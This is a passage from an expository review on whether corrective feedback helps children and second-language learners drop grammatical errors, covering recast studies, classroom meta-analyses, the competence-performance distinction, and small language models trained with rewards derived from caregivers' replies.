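Some of this spread comes from what each team chose to count, but some of it is probably real. Missing articles are among the most common errors small children make, so if parents recast more than a third of those but only 15% of errors overall, they must recast some other errors very rarely. The signal also fades with age, and after about the third year parents' recasts depend weakly or not at all on whether the child made an error.

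Responses other than recasts may also give children feedback. In a large corpus study, Nikolaus, Prévot and Fourtassi (2023) found signals in acknowledgements, such as "uh-huh", and in clarification requests, such as "Hm?"

### How many replies a child would need

A parent who repeats a fifth of a child's wrong sentences also repeats some of the right ones, so a single repetition is weak evidence of an error. Marcus (1993), in *Negative evidence in language acquisition*, called this "noisy feedback" and calculated that a child would have to say the same sentence, word for word, at least 85 times before the parent's replies showed whether it was wrong.

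The likelihood ratios that quantify indirect negative evidence give a similar number. Suppose a parent repeats 21% of wrong sentences and 12% of right ones. Each repetition then favours "wrong" by 21 to 12, or 1.75 to 1. Each reply of any other kind favours "right" by 88 to 79, or about 1.11 to 1. A child who says a wrong sentence 100 times can expect about 21 repetitions and 79 other replies, and the combined odds in favour of "wrong" are

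1.75^21 × (79/88)^79 ≈ 25 to 1

A child who starts with no opinion needs about 91 attempts to reach 95% certainty (odds of 19 to 1), assuming an average run of replies. A child who fixes the number of attempts in advance, and wants to be wrong no more than one time in 20 in either direction, needs about 180.

The result depends heavily on the gap between the two rates. If the parent repeated 30% of wrong sentences instead of 21%, the gap would double and the number of attempts would fall from 91 to about 26.

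No child says the same sentence 91 times to learn from the replies, but a child might not need to, because replies to different sentences can bear on the same mistake. Adam, Eve and Sarah left out articles 4,459 times in the sessions that Morgan and colleagues analysed, which covered only a small part of the children's lives. If a child treats all these omissions as instances of one pattern, 91 replies are not many. But to do that, the child must already group "See ball" with "I want piece of it". Pinker raised the same objection to indirect negative evidence.

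The plurals collected by Waller and colleagues seem to offer a much clearer signal. Adults changed the form of the word after 50 of 197 errors, but after only three of 2,221 correct plurals. In those three cases, an adult answered "children" with "childrens" twice and "feet" with "feets" once. Adults were therefore almost 190 times as likely to change an error as a correct plural. Although errors were rare, 50 of the 53 changed plurals followed one. Since adults changed about a quarter of the errors, a child who keeps saying "mouses" would hear "mice" in reply after about four attempts on average.

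However, Marcus had anticipated this kind of result. Because nearly everything parents say is grammatical, if a researcher classifies each reply by comparing it with what the child said, the categories will correlate with the child's errors even if the parents ignore grammar. An adult who mentions mice will normally say "mice", which counts as a repetition if the child said "mice" and as a correction if the child said "mouses".

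The plural data fit this explanation well. Adults used a plural of the child's word, either repeated or changed, after 42% of errors and 39% of correct plurals. So they were about equally likely to keep talking about the same thing whether or not the child had made a mistake. They repeated the child's mistake after 16% of errors.

A reply like this may not be a reaction to the error, but the child could still learn from it. The child has just said "mouses" and now hears "mice" used for the same animals. Any remark about mice contains the word "mice", but this one comes just after the child's own attempt. Only an experiment can show whether that timing makes a difference.

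The objection mostly doesn't apply to acknowledgements and clarification requests, because "uh-huh" and "Hm?" are recognisable whatever the child said before. But they don't contain the correct form.

The absence of a rewording is much less informative than its presence. Waller and colleagues calculated that knowing whether an adult reworded the plural removes only 0.072 of the 0.407 bits of uncertainty about whether the child got the plural right. Three quarters of errors drew no rewording, so a child who treated the absence of one as approval would take most of its errors to be correct.

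### What a child has to do with a recast

According to Morgan and colleagues, a recast can work as a correction only if the child can tell it apart from other replies, interpret it as a correction, and re-evaluate its own grammar.

Recasts are hard for a child to identify. The child can recognise "That's wrong" by its form, but a reply is a recast only because of how it relates to the child's sentence. The child has to remember what it said, compare that with the reply and decide whether the difference is a grammatical correction. Parents also add words to describe the scene more fully, or reorder them for emphasis. To pick out only the changes that matter for grammar, the child would need to know the grammar already.

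Recasts are difficult for a child to interpret because many rewordings don't correct anything. A child says, "He turned the light on", and the parent answers, "Yes, he turned on the light", though both sentences are grammatical. Parents also often reword their own sentences. A child who took every rewording as a correction would regularly hear adults use the forms they had supposedly corrected.

A corrected child still has to work out which rule to change. A child who says "See ball" and hears "See the ball" might conclude that every noun needs an article, or every singular noun, or every noun for a solid object. The recast provides a better sentence, but the child has to generalise from it just as from any other example.

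There is decent evidence that children notice some of this feedback. According to Morgan and colleagues, the psychologist Michael Jeffrey Farrar (1992) found that 23-month-olds were two to three times more likely to imitate a grammatical ending or small word if it came in a corrective recast than in another kind of reply. But they were also three times more likely to repeat their original mistake after a recast. Perhaps recasts keep the child on the same topic, which would increase both.

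In Chouinard and Clark's study, children repeated the corrected part of the parent's reply, acknowledged the reply with a "yeah", took up new information from it, or rejected it when the parent had misunderstood. The rejections are good evidence that children compare the reply with what they meant, but weaker evidence that they compare the grammar, since a child can object to the wrong meaning without noticing any difference in form.

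Children rarely gave any visible sign of learning from corrections of errors like "mouses". After the 50 corrected plurals, Waller and colleagues found only seven replies in which the child tried the word again, five with the same mistake and two with the right form. Most of the children moved on, as people do in conversation. A child can take in a word without saying it back, so these counts don't show that the other 43 corrections had no effect.

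### Do recasts make errors disappear?

Earlier studies had shown that children start to use constructions that adults put into recasts. Morgan and colleagues point out that this isn't enough to solve the problem of overgeneralisation, because a child who learns to say "the ball" may go on saying "ball" as well. A correction should reduce the wrong form's share of all attempts.

They therefore returned to Adam, Eve and Sarah and followed two errors over time. The first was leaving out an article before a singular noun that needs one, as in "Lady hat on". The second was omitting or misplacing the auxiliary verb in a question that starts with a word like "what" or "why". They had more than 9,000 nouns and more than 4,000 questions, each with the adult's reply.

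A child who switches from the wrong form to the right one isn't necessarily correcting an error. The three children often used the same noun both with and without an article in a single turn, before any adult had spoken, dropping the article 97 times and adding it 83 times. *The prompt hypothesis* (2005), a study of clarification questions, therefore compares switches from wrong to right with switches in the opposite direction. To address the same problem, Morgan and colleagues compared what happened after recasts with what happened after replies that continued the conversation without addressing the error.

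The children did no better after recasts than when the adult simply moved on, and sometimes did worse. After leaving out an article, Adam used one with the next noun 34% of the time if the adult had moved on and 23% of the time if the adult had recast the sentence. For Eve the figures were 37% and 29%. Most of the other comparisons showed no reliable difference, including those that followed a single noun from one use to the next. When the team tested each recording session separately, four of 79 results were statistically significant, about as many as chance would produce, and they were split evenly between recasts and moving on.

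A recast might still take weeks to have an effect. The running total of recasts did rise along with each child's grammar, but so would the running total of animal crackers the child had eaten, as the paper notes. To get around this, the team borrowed a method from economics, where researchers ask whether interest rates are a "leading indicator" of employment. The method has three parts:

1. Remove any steady upward or downward trend from the child's grammar scores and from the rate of recasts.
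2. Predict each session's grammar score from the scores in earlier sessions.
3. Add the rate of recasts in earlier sessions and see whether the prediction improves.

The prediction improved for articles in all three children and for questions in Adam and Sarah. Eve's recordings had too few sessions with questions to analyse. But in most cases, more recasts in one session predicted worse grammar over the next several weeks.

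Morgan and colleagues suggest that recasts encourage variety. A child who hears their sentence in a new form may take it as another acceptable way to say the same thing. This would explain why recasts help children pick up new forms without helping them drop old ones, and it might even prolong their use of the old ones.

There are good reasons to be cautious about the negative result, and several are visible in the paper itself. Parents can only recast errors, but the team measured recasts per noun, not per error. Suppose a parent recasts a third of all missing articles. If the child omits 60 articles in 100 nouns, the rate is 20 recasts per 100 nouns. If the child omits only 30, the rate falls to 10, even though the parent is just as likely to recast each error. A high rate of recasts is therefore partly a sign that the child is in a period of frequent errors, which may well continue into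 the next session.

Including the child's earlier scores in the prediction is meant to remove this effect, but it works only as well as those scores measure how the child was doing. For Adam's questions, none of the earlier scores stayed in the final equation, so the rate of recasts could easily have been a proxy for the rate of errors.

Removing the steady trend can also hide a benefit of recasts. If parents supply recasts at a fairly constant rate and each one helps a little, the child improves steadily, and the first step of the method removes that improvement from the data. The samples were also small, with only 20 sessions for Eve, so the team used a loose threshold for keeping terms in the equations for articles and relied on agreement between the children. For both Eve and Sarah, the effect of recasts on articles turned positive at the longest delay, and for Sarah this was the largest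 effect in the equation.

The study is strong evidence against the idea that each recast quickly reduces the error a little, because articles are recast so often that an immediate benefit should have been easy to see. It is much weaker evidence that recasts slow children's learning.

### Experiments on timing

In a 1997 experiment with 36 children, whose average age was three years and ten months, Matthew Saxton made sure that they heard the right form of a verb equally often and varied only when they heard it. He taught them six invented verbs with irregular past tenses, such as "pell", which became "pold". For some verbs, the child heard the right past tense first. For others, the child tried to produce it, typically got it wrong ("pelled"), and then heard the right form.

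The children used the right form more often, and made fewer errors, when they had heard it as a correction. Waller and colleagues estimated the effect at 5.2 standard deviations, compared with the 0.8 that psychologists usually call large. Saxton and colleagues found the same advantage the following year in a five-week study. Saxton's explanation is that a child who hears "pold" straight after saying "pelled" can see that the two are alternatives with the same function, and so has a reason to drop one.

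Waller and colleagues tested whether this would hold when nobody was obviously teaching. They played an online game with three- and four-year-olds in which the child helped to repair an experimenter's broken "dream machine" by describing pictures. The pictures included mice, geese, teeth and other things with irregular plurals. In the "modelled" condition, the experimenter used the right plural before the child's turn. In the "reformulated" condition, the child spoke first and the experimenter then gave the right plural. The children named the pictures before and after the game.

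| Errors on irregular plurals | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment, modelled | 68% | 48% |
| First experiment, reformulated | 69% | 64% |
| Second experiment, modelled | 81% | 55% |
| Second experiment, reformulated | 85% | 61% |

In the first experiment, with 56 children, those who heard the right form beforehand improved significantly more. The small improvement after reformulations could have been chance. But the task required counting the objects as well as naming them ("one snake and two snowmen"), and Waller and colleagues suspected the children were concentrating on the numbers.

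In the second experiment, the children no longer had to count. They only had to say which things had moved into the dream, so the nouns were the main content of the answer. Each of the 99 children received both reformulations and models, with different words for each. This time the children learned from reformulations too, about as much as they did from models.

The change between the two experiments suggests that children use a correction when they are already attending to the word it corrects. It doesn't prove this, because the second experiment also had more children and a more sensitive design. But the explanation fits McNeill's anecdote and conversations at home, where a child talking about mice is usually more interested in the animals than in the plural form.

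Several things could explain the difference from Saxton's results. Saxton's task was openly about learning words. The children had also never said "pelled" before that day, whereas many had probably been saying "mouses" for a year or more. Waller and colleagues think that each time a child says a wrong form, the habit gets a little stronger, which can cancel out the benefit of the correction that follows. If so, correction works best on new mistakes and less well on established ones like "mouses".

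The dream-machine game also gave children unequal practice at producing the right form. A child who heard "snakes and snowmen" then said "snowmen", whereas a child who said "snowmans" and then heard "snowmen" went straight on to the next picture. Asking children to repeat the correction might have made up the difference, but Waller and colleagues decided against it because children so rarely do this at home. The comparison is therefore realistic but doesn't isolate the effect of timing. The experiments took about 15 minutes and included no later test, so they can't show whether either kind of learning would have lasted until the following week.

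### Whether children need correction

Even if correction helps children when they are paying attention, it may not be what gets them from "mouses" to "mice". Marcus argues that no kind of noisy feedback reaches all children, at all ages, for all types of error. If some children learn to avoid an error without a particular kind of feedback, that feedback can't be necessary for learning to avoid it.

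In the question data, recasts made up 26% of the replies to Eve's faulty questions, but only 8% of the replies to Adam's and 6% of those to Sarah's. Adam's and Sarah's questions still became more grammatical. Recasts also contained only about 5% of the articles that adults used in the recordings and 3% of their "what" and "why" questions. Morgan and colleagues infer that if a child ever has a sudden insight into its own mistake, an ordinary sentence is much more likely than a recast to have prompted it.

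That argument is persuasive about recasts but less conclusive about feedback as a whole. Different families might give different kinds of feedback, so that a child who hears few recasts gets more puzzled looks or more requests to say it again. Children could then do without any particular kind but still need some feedback. To rule that out, researchers would have to find children who get almost no feedback of any sort and see how they speak, since no experimenter could create those conditions deliberately.

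Marcus concludes that children must have internal mechanisms for unlearning their errors. This follows in a broad sense, since even a child who is corrected constantly needs some internal way to learn from the corrections. But the mechanisms need not be specific to grammar, as Ramscar and colleagues' model of plurals shows.

Parents seldom tell children that their grammar is wrong, but they often follow a child's error with the correct form, particularly with two-year-olds, whether or not they mean it as a correction. Children respond to some of these replies, though often to the meaning rather than the grammar. Correction can speed up learning when the word matters to what the child is doing, and the best results so far are for words the child has only just met. Nobody has shown that children need correction to learn the grammar of their first language, and it seems unlikely that they need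 recasts in particular.

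## When a change in output is a change in knowledge

A child who stops saying "mouses" may have learned that the plural is "mice", or may have learned only that "mouses" makes adults interrupt. The error count falls by the same amount in either case. The two are easier to tell apart in second-language classrooms, where teachers correct students often and experimenters can choose which students receive corrections.

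### Competence and performance

In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, a speaker's knowledge of the language, from performance, the use of the language in actual situations. Linguists still use this distinction. Chomsky's theory describes an idealised speaker who knows the language perfectly and never forgets the start of a sentence, loses concentration or makes a slip.

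English speakers understand "The rat the cat bit died", but hardly anyone can follow "The rat the cat the dog chased bit died", which only applies the same rule once more. In Chomsky's account, their grammar allows the longer sentence, but their limited memory stops them from following it.

Researchers can observe only performance. Even people's judgments of whether a sentence sounds right depend partly on memory, attention and guesses about what the researcher wants. Someone who fails on the longer sentence might know the general rule and run out of memory, or might know a narrower rule that allows only one such clause inside another. Giving them a pencil and plenty of time would help to distinguish these cases. If they can then work out that the dog chased the cat, they probably already knew the general rule, though they might have invented it on the spot.

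### Four tests

If feedback has changed what a learner knows, the change should carry over to cases the feedback didn't cover. It should appear in the learner's judgements as well as in speech. It should also last over time and persist when circumstances change.

Suppose a four-year-old keeps saying "we goed to the park". For two weeks a parent answers every "goed" with "went", and the child stops saying it. But when a puppet says "Grandma goed home", the child tells the puppet that this was a good way to say it.

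The corrections were all about trips, so we could test whether the change carries over by listening for "the milk went bad" and "the lights went out". If the child says both, it has learned something about the verb and not just a stock phrase. Other verbs would be a poor test, because "went" is an exception, and a child could learn it and still say "runned".

The child fails the judgement test, which suggests that its grammar still contains "goed" alongside "went". However, small children tend to say yes to puppets, and they often judge whether a sentence is true rather than how it is worded. Adults also accept words from other dialects that they would never use themselves. The result would be stronger evidence if the child rejected "Grandma home goed" in the same session.

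We can't tell whether a change in output is a change in knowledge from how long it lasts. A month later the child still doesn't say "goed" at home, but a habit of avoiding a word can last as long as knowledge does, and people also forget things they knew.

Then the child tells a friend an exciting story, with no parent nearby, and says "goed" twice. It may have been choosing its words more carefully around the parent. But on Chomsky's definition, excitement can make performance depart from competence, so a relapse doesn't prove ignorance. An adult who knows "went" might also slip but would probably notice, unlike a child who finds nothing wrong with "goed".

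The simplest way to reconcile these conflicting tests is to suppose that the child has learned that "went" is the past tense of "go" but not that "goed" is wrong. Gaining the correct form without losing the incorrect one is the difficulty behind the no-negative-evidence argument. Asking whether the child's knowledge changed is too vague, because the child has learned only one of these two facts.

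Adult students often show the reverse pattern. They reject an error in a written exercise and then make it in conversation.

### Learned and acquired knowledge

In the early 1980s the linguist Stephen Krashen explained the adult pattern by proposing that students have two separate kinds of knowledge. Acquired knowledge comes unconsciously from understanding what people say, as it does in children, and learned knowledge comes from studying rules. Students use acquired knowledge to produce speech and can use learned knowledge only to edit the result, through what Krashen called the Monitor. They can use the Monitor only if they know the rule, are thinking about correctness and, in Krashen's early accounts, have enough time.

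Correction adds to learned knowledge, and Krashen held that learned knowledge never turns into acquired knowledge. If so, correction should help students on grammar tests but do little for their conversation. The theory is hard to refute because corrected students also hear plenty of examples, and Krashen can credit those examples if the students start speaking more accurately.

Schwartz (1993), in *On Explicit and Negative Data Effecting and Affecting Competence and Linguistic Behavior*, defends a similar conclusion with an argument about how the mind works. The argument relies on the philosopher Jerry Fodor's theory that the mind contains specialised modules, and it runs roughly as follows:

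1. Linguistic competence develops in a mental faculty that works separately from general reasoning.
2. That faculty can use only one kind of input, namely utterances in context.
3. "You can't say that" is a fact about the language, and students understand it through general reasoning, as they would a fact about geography.
4. Nothing converts such facts into a form that the language faculty can use.
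5. So correction can give students knowledge and change how they speak, but it can't build competence.

The first premise is controversial, and the plural-learning model of Ramscar and colleagues has no such faculty. The second premise doesn't rule out recasts, because a recast contains a correct sentence and can serve as an example. The argument therefore applies mainly to explanations and to responses like "No" or "Try again".

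The fourth premise is the most doubtful, because correction could work indirectly. According to *Consciousness in SLA*, a review of research on second-language acquisition, Richard Schmidt argues that learners must notice a form before they can take it in. A correction might make a student notice "went" the next ten times someone says it. Schwartz could accept this, since the knowledge would still come from the ten examples, but the student would not have learned from them without the correction.

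Practice may be another route. Some researchers think people learn a language as they learn other skills, first applying a rule with effort and eventually applying it automatically. Schwartz can reply that automatic use of a rule is still not competence. But if a student's use of "went" passed all four tests, it would be hard to say what evidence could show that the student lacked competence.

### Where to put "often"

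French speakers say "Marie regarde souvent la télévision", literally "Mary watches often television". English speakers say "Mary often watches television", an order that French doesn't allow. A French speaker learning English therefore has to add one order and drop the other. English sentences provide plenty of evidence for the new order, but none shows that the old one is wrong.

In 1991 the linguist Lydia White reported an experiment with French-speaking schoolchildren in Quebec who were taking intensive English courses. For two weeks, some classes were taught and corrected on where adverbs go, while others studied how to form questions. The children in the adverb classes improved sharply and began to reject "Mary watches often television", which the other children went on accepting. The gain was still there several weeks later, but much of it had gone when White retested some of the children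 after a year.

White's results pass the test of judgement and, for a while, the test of lasting, but Schwartz and Magda Gubala-Ryzak argued in 1992 that the results fail the test of carrying over. English does allow an adverb after the verb in "Mary walks quickly to school", but the children who had taken the adverb lessons tended to reject sentences like this too. They seemed to be following a crude rule against putting adverbs after verbs. White disputed this interpretation in a reply the same year.

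Trahey and White (1993), in *Positive Evidence and Preemption in the Second Language Classroom*, then gave 54 French-speaking 11-year-olds two weeks of materials full of naturally used English adverbs, with no lessons or corrections about where adverbs go. They tested the children on four tasks before the two weeks, immediately afterwards and three weeks later. The children used the English order far more than before, but their use of the French order fell little or not at all.

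The persistence of the French order is hard to reconcile with some linguists' view that a single setting in the learner's grammar controls both orders. If hearing "Mary often watches television" switched the setting to English, the French order should have disappeared. Its persistence is also hard to reconcile with statistical pre-emption, since the children kept hearing one order where the other would have expressed the same meaning. Boyd and Goldberg's students learned from far less, but they already had a similar restriction in their native language, whereas these children had spoken French all their lives.

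Two weeks may have been too short. *Verb movement in the L2 acquisition of English by adult native speakers*, a study of French-speaking secondary-school and university students, did not support the common belief that such errors persist into very advanced stages. Students may eventually drop the French word order, though the study can't show whether examples or corrections lead them to do so.

Feedback has also had some success with the verbs behind Baker's version of the no-negative-evidence argument. Carroll and Swain (1993), in *Explicit and Implicit Negative Feedback*, taught 100 Spanish-speaking adults how "tell the story to Bill" becomes "tell Bill the story", then gave different groups different responses to their mistakes, ranging from an explanation of which verbs allow the change to "Are you sure?" Students who got feedback did better than those who got none, and explanations helped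 most. Schwartz would call the result learned knowledge, since the students were thinking about grammar throughout.

### What the experiments add up to

A meta-analysis converts the results of many experiments to a common scale, usually Cohen's d:

d = (average score with correction − average score without) / standard deviation

Lyster and Saito (2010), in *Oral Feedback in Classroom SLA*, combined 15 classroom studies of 827 students and found an average effect size (d) of 0.74. If scores follow a bell curve, this puts the average corrected student ahead of about 77% of uncorrected ones. The effect averaged 0.63 on tests within a week and 0.84 on tests two to six weeks later. Only ten of the studies included a later test, so the difference doesn't show that the benefit grew, but there was no sign of it fading.

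| How the studies tested students | Number of studies | Effect (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Free production, with few constraints | 5 | 0.97 |
| Controlled production, where the task requires the form | 9 | 0.70 |
| Judging whether sentences are grammatical | 5 | 0.45 |

Correction helped free production most. Krashen and Schwartz would lead us to expect it to help more with judging sentences, because students can then stop and consult a rule, which they have less opportunity to do when speaking freely. Lyster and Saito suggest that free production benefited most because the students received their corrections while speaking, so free speech was the test most like their training.

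That explanation makes the result weaker evidence of a change in knowledge, because the circumstances had hardly changed. The pattern also resembles that of a child who stops saying "goed" but still accepts it. The same figures could therefore be cited to argue that feedback mainly changes performance or that Krashen was wrong.

The ranking may be unreliable, because different studies used different tests and only the gap between free production and judgement was statistically significant. Alison Mackey and Jaemyung Goo's 2007 meta-analysis of conversational interaction found larger immediate effects in controlled production than in free production. John Norris and Lourdes Ortega's 2000 meta-analysis of language teaching found much smaller effects for free production and judgement than for controlled tests.

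Lyster and Saito also compared recasts with prompts, which withhold the right form and push students to find it themselves. Students who got prompts improved by 1.14 standard deviations from the first test to the last, and those who got recasts improved by 0.70. Students can only supply a form they already partly know, so prompting looks like practice in retrieving knowledge. Michael Long objected to prompts for this reason, arguing that the goal should be to acquire new knowledge. Lyster answered that students also need chances to consolidate what they have met before.

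*The Effectiveness of Corrective Feedback in SLA* (Li, 2010) combined 33 studies, a third of them unpublished dissertations, and found a medium effect that lasted. John Truscott, in *The Effectiveness of Error Correction*, reports that the average was about 0.6 after Li removed outliers and about 0.55 after an adjustment for missing studies. Laboratory studies showed larger effects than classroom studies. *The Effectiveness of Explicit Corrective Feedback in the Second Language Classroom* (2016), a later meta-analysis of explicit spoken correction, found only a small effect and could not confirm that it lasted.

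### Truscott's case against correction

Truscott has argued since 1996 that teachers should stop correcting grammar in students' writing. The original argument was that correction doesn't improve writing in the long run, makes students anxious and takes time from more useful work. Truscott later extended it to spoken correction.

Truscott thinks most meta-analyses measure the wrong thing, because students learn a language to express their ideas and feelings, and filling in verb endings or judging sentences doesn't show whether they can. Truscott's 2007 meta-analysis included only tests of practical use and found an average effect of −0.155 across five studies that compared corrected and uncorrected students. In seven studies that tracked corrected students over time, accuracy improved by only 0.148.

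At the other extreme, Jane Russell and Nina Spada reported an effect of 1.16 in 2006. Truscott found that three of the studies they included, with effects of 1.25 to 2.18, had only measured whether students could fix errors with help. In two of these, students rewrote an essay after a teacher had marked the mistakes. Russell and Spada had also entered one result as 0.74 when it was −0.74. In an experiment that Truscott ran with Angela Yi-ping Hsu, students who had received corrections revised their essays more accurately than other students but did no better on a new piece of writing, which is why revision is a bad measure of learning.

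Truscott puts particular weight on the finding that longer courses of correction produce smaller effects, since more correction should produce more learning. Li found this pattern, but Lyster and Saito found the opposite, with an effect of 1.13 for courses of more than seven hours and 0.57 for courses of one to three hours. Their figure for long courses comes from only three studies, two of them with children of about 11, who may respond to correction more than adults do. Truscott also says that the short studies tend to be the artificial ones, which makes it hard to know whether length or artificiality explains the difference.

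Dana Ferris replied in 1999 that clear, selective correction helps at least some students with some kinds of error. Truscott favours studies in which the uncorrected students got something else, such as comments on the content of their essays. These studies can help a teacher decide how to spend an hour, but they can't show that correction teaches nothing, because the comments may have helped too. Five studies are also too few to distinguish a slightly harmful effect from a slightly helpful one.

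Truscott's criticism of the tests is stronger than the conclusion that correction doesn't work. Many experiments trained and tested students on the same narrow exercise, so they can't show that a change carries over to new circumstances. Still, the classroom results for free production are large enough to count against the claim that correction never helps students speak more accurately. *Written Languaging with Direct Feedback in Beginner CSL Writing*, a 2026 study of students of Chinese, describes how researchers have since turned to which kinds of feedback help which learners.

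### Can a neural network have competence?

After training, a language model's parameters normally stay fixed, but its replies vary with the wording of the prompt, the length of the conversation and the random choice of tokens. One could therefore treat the parameters as the model's competence and the replies as its performance. Researchers draw a similar distinction when they rephrase a question, or allow several attempts and measure pass@k, before deciding that a model can't answer.

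A serious objection is that Chomsky's distinction requires a grammar that stays the same while the machinery that uses it works better or worse, and a neural network has no such separation. A pencil can help a person process a sentence without changing their grammar. In a neural network, the same parameters both store what the model knows and do the processing, so a network with a better memory would be a different network. The parameters also fix the probability of every reply to any prompt, and nothing in the network marks some of those probabilities as knowledge and others as slips. Researchers draw that line themselves, so they can defend any claim about a model's competence by blaming its failures on performance.

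The objection rules out assuming that a network contains a separate grammar, but researchers can still ask what a model can do across a range of conditions if they name the conditions in advance. In this weaker sense the distinction is usable, and the four tests still apply with some changes. Lasting until next month means little for a model whose parameters don't change, so the equivalent test is whether the change survives further training. The judgement test also needs care. Jennifer Hu and Roger Levy showed in 2023 that asking a model which of two sentences is better can give a different answer from comparing the probabilities it assigns to them, and that the probabilities are generally the better guide.

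Kristensen-McLachlan and colleagues used next-word probabilities to measure a drop in subject-verb agreement in a model trained with RLHF. If the drop also appeared with different prompts and in judgements of whole sentences, that would be better evidence that the model had lost the rule. Researchers could then train the model on a few hundred sentences of ordinary text. If agreement returned to the base model's level, the rule had probably survived, since so few sentences could hardly teach it from scratch.

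## Language models trained on child-directed speech and caregiver feedback

Researchers can test what feedback adds to examples by training a language model on examples, copying it, training one copy further on feedback, and comparing the two. Doing the same with children would require raising the same child twice, once with feedback and once without. Researchers can also give each copy of a model only one kind of feedback, whereas a child gets every kind at once. Fourtassi points out that scientists can control what an animal experiences as it develops, but no animal can stand in for a child learning a language.

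### Turning caregivers' replies into a reward

Nikolaus and Fourtassi (2026), in *Modeling Children's Grammar Learning via Caregiver Feedback in Natural Conversations*, asked whether clarification requests such as "Hm?" could improve a model's grammar beyond what it had learned from examples. Their method had four steps:

1. Train a small model to predict speech addressed to children, using transcripts from CHILDES, a large archive of family conversations. This model is the baseline.
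2. Train a reward model on real exchanges, so that it predicts from a child's utterance whether the caregiver asked for clarification.
3. Have a copy of the baseline produce utterances, score each one with the reward model, and use reinforcement learning to favour those that are unlikely to draw a clarification request.
4. Compare the grammar of the two copies.

The copy trained on feedback produced more grammatical utterances than the baseline, but it did no better on standard tests of grammatical knowledge.

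The reward model makes the learner's task much easier than a child's. A child who says "See ball" gets one reply, which may or may not be a "Hm?", and would need many replies to detect a reliable pattern. The reward model has already learned from many exchanges, so its score estimates how caregivers react on average. The learner also gets far more feedback. In Liu and colleagues' version of the experiment, training could last for 6,000 rounds of 1,024 utterances, or about six million scored attempts. These simulations can therefore show that caregivers' replies contain usable information about grammar, but not that a child could extract it.

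### Two ways to measure grammar

The standard tests use minimal pairs, which are pairs of sentences that differ only in what makes one of them ungrammatical, such as "The dogs in the park are jumping" and "The dog in the park are jumping". A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing would score 50%. The best-known collection is BLiMP, the Benchmark of Linguistic Minimal Pairs. Zorro is a simpler version that uses only words found in CHILDES.

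The alternative is to let the model produce sentences freely and count the errors. Since nobody can check hundreds of thousands of utterances by hand, Nikolaus and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic Annotation of Grammaticality in Child-Caregiver Conversations*, trained a classifier to do it. The classifier learned from three people's judgements of whether children's utterances in 20 transcripts were grammatical in context.

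Feedback can reduce a model's errors in free production without changing its minimal-pair score. Suppose a model produces "he is a lion" 60% of the time and "he a lion" 40% of the time, and feedback shifts the split to 90% and 10%. The model now makes a quarter as many errors, but its score on this minimal pair is the same because it already preferred the right sentence. A minimal-pair score rises only if feedback reverses a wrong preference. It is therefore closer to a test of whether the learner's judgements have changed, while free production measures what the learner tends to say.

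### Four kinds of feedback

Liu and colleagues extended the method to four kinds of feedback. They trained baselines on 100,000, one million and 10 million words of caregivers' speech, then trained copies of each baseline with different rewards. A child might hear 10 million words in about a year. They repeated the training with three random starting points for the baseline and three for the feedback stage, so that the results wouldn't depend on a lucky run.

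The table shows how much each reward changed the probability that the classifier labeled an utterance grammatical. A change of +.077 means 7.7 more grammatical utterances per 100. The estimates adjust for utterance length and the number of non-words.

| What the reward favoured | 1 million words | 10 million words |
|---|---|---|
| Utterances whose structure caregivers re-use | +.077 | +.060 |
| Utterances that don't draw a clarification request | +.050 | +.031 |
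| Utterances that draw an acknowledgement, such as "okay" | +.017 (may be chance) | +.017 (may be chance) |
| Utterances that draw a warm or approving reply | −.038 | −.031 |
| Utterances that draw a reply close in meaning | −.092 | −.061 |

The models trained on only 100,000 words produced so many non-words that the effects of feedback were hard to see. A second measure of grammaticality, based on grammar-correction software, gave broadly similar results.

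The most helpful reward was for what Liu and colleagues call structural alignment, the caregiver's re-use of the child's sentence structure. They measured it by comparing pairs of neighbouring parts of speech. If a child says "The dog is barking" and the parent answers "The dog is hungry", both sentences contain an article followed by a noun and a noun followed by "is". Only the last pair differs, so the reply scores two out of three. They suggest that competent speakers naturally re-use well-formed structures more often, so caregivers could support grammar without trying to teach it.

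Marcus's objection to earlier studies of recasts also applies to this measure, because a child's grammatical sentence tends to share more structure with the reply than an ungrammatical one would, even if the parent ignores the child's grammar. A learner can still use this information, whatever the parent's reasons. But it may reveal little beyond which structures are common in caregivers' speech, and the baseline model had already trained on that speech.

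Replies close in meaning had the opposite effect, probably because caregivers often recast errors. If a child says "he a lion" and the parent answers "Yes, he's a lion", the meanings are almost identical. The reward model therefore learns to give "he a lion" a high score, and reinforcement learning makes the error more common. The recast contains the correct form, but this method turns it into a score and discards the words. Children hear those words, so the result is a poor guide to how they respond to recasts.

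Warm replies encouraged longer utterances, which gave the model more chances to make mistakes. Rewarding replies close in meaning led the model to use more content words and a wider vocabulary than the other natural rewards did. Liu and colleagues conclude that different kinds of feedback may support different parts of language learning.

The positive results should be read with caution for two reasons. The first is that the classifier made mistakes, accepting "we will shall we put it all together?" and rejecting "come down the street". Such mistakes matter less if they affect all the models equally, and the second measure gives some reassurance. The other reason is that a model can avoid errors by sticking to easy sentences. The published examples of grammatical output from the model trained on structural alignment were "so that is a duck", "he is a turtle", "you are a good boy" and "i am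 a monkey". The baseline's examples included "have you not any other little boys?" Four examples are weak evidence, and Liu and colleagues did allow for length, but length doesn't capture how difficult a sentence is to get right.

### What the idealised reward shows

None of the natural rewards reliably improved scores on BLiMP or Zorro. Liu and colleagues also tried an idealised reward from a model trained to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, which improved both the minimal-pair scores and free production.

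The result with the idealised reward shows that a learner can improve on these tests from only a score for each of its own utterances, if the scores carry the right information. This rules out two explanations for the flat test scores, that reinforcement learning can't improve a small model's grammar and that the tests were too hard for it. The natural rewards apparently didn't carry enough of the right information.

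However, the idealised reward model had trained on sentences from BLiMP and Zorro, with labels showing which were grammatical. The learner never trained on those sentences, but the rewards it received came from a model fitted to the tests it would later take. The result shows what is possible when feedback targets the tested constructions, but not whether accurate feedback on everyday mistakes would carry over to those constructions.

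BLiMP and Zorro don't target a common kind of error in children's speech. According to Fourtassi, at least 40% of children's errors leave out something obligatory, such as the subject in "Need some milk". Reinforcement learning acts only on what the model produces, so it may most strongly discourage errors that these tests don't examine. Liu and colleagues therefore warn against concluding that natural feedback leaves grammatical knowledge unchanged, and they call for new tests built around the errors that children and models make.

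The models' errors may not match the children's either. The baselines were trained only on caregivers' speech, so they produce parent-like sentences ("because you can see mummy's poorly sick"), whereas the reward models were trained on reactions to children. A reward model trained on thousands of examples of missing subjects may do little to improve a baseline that seldom omits them.

### Rewarding successful communication

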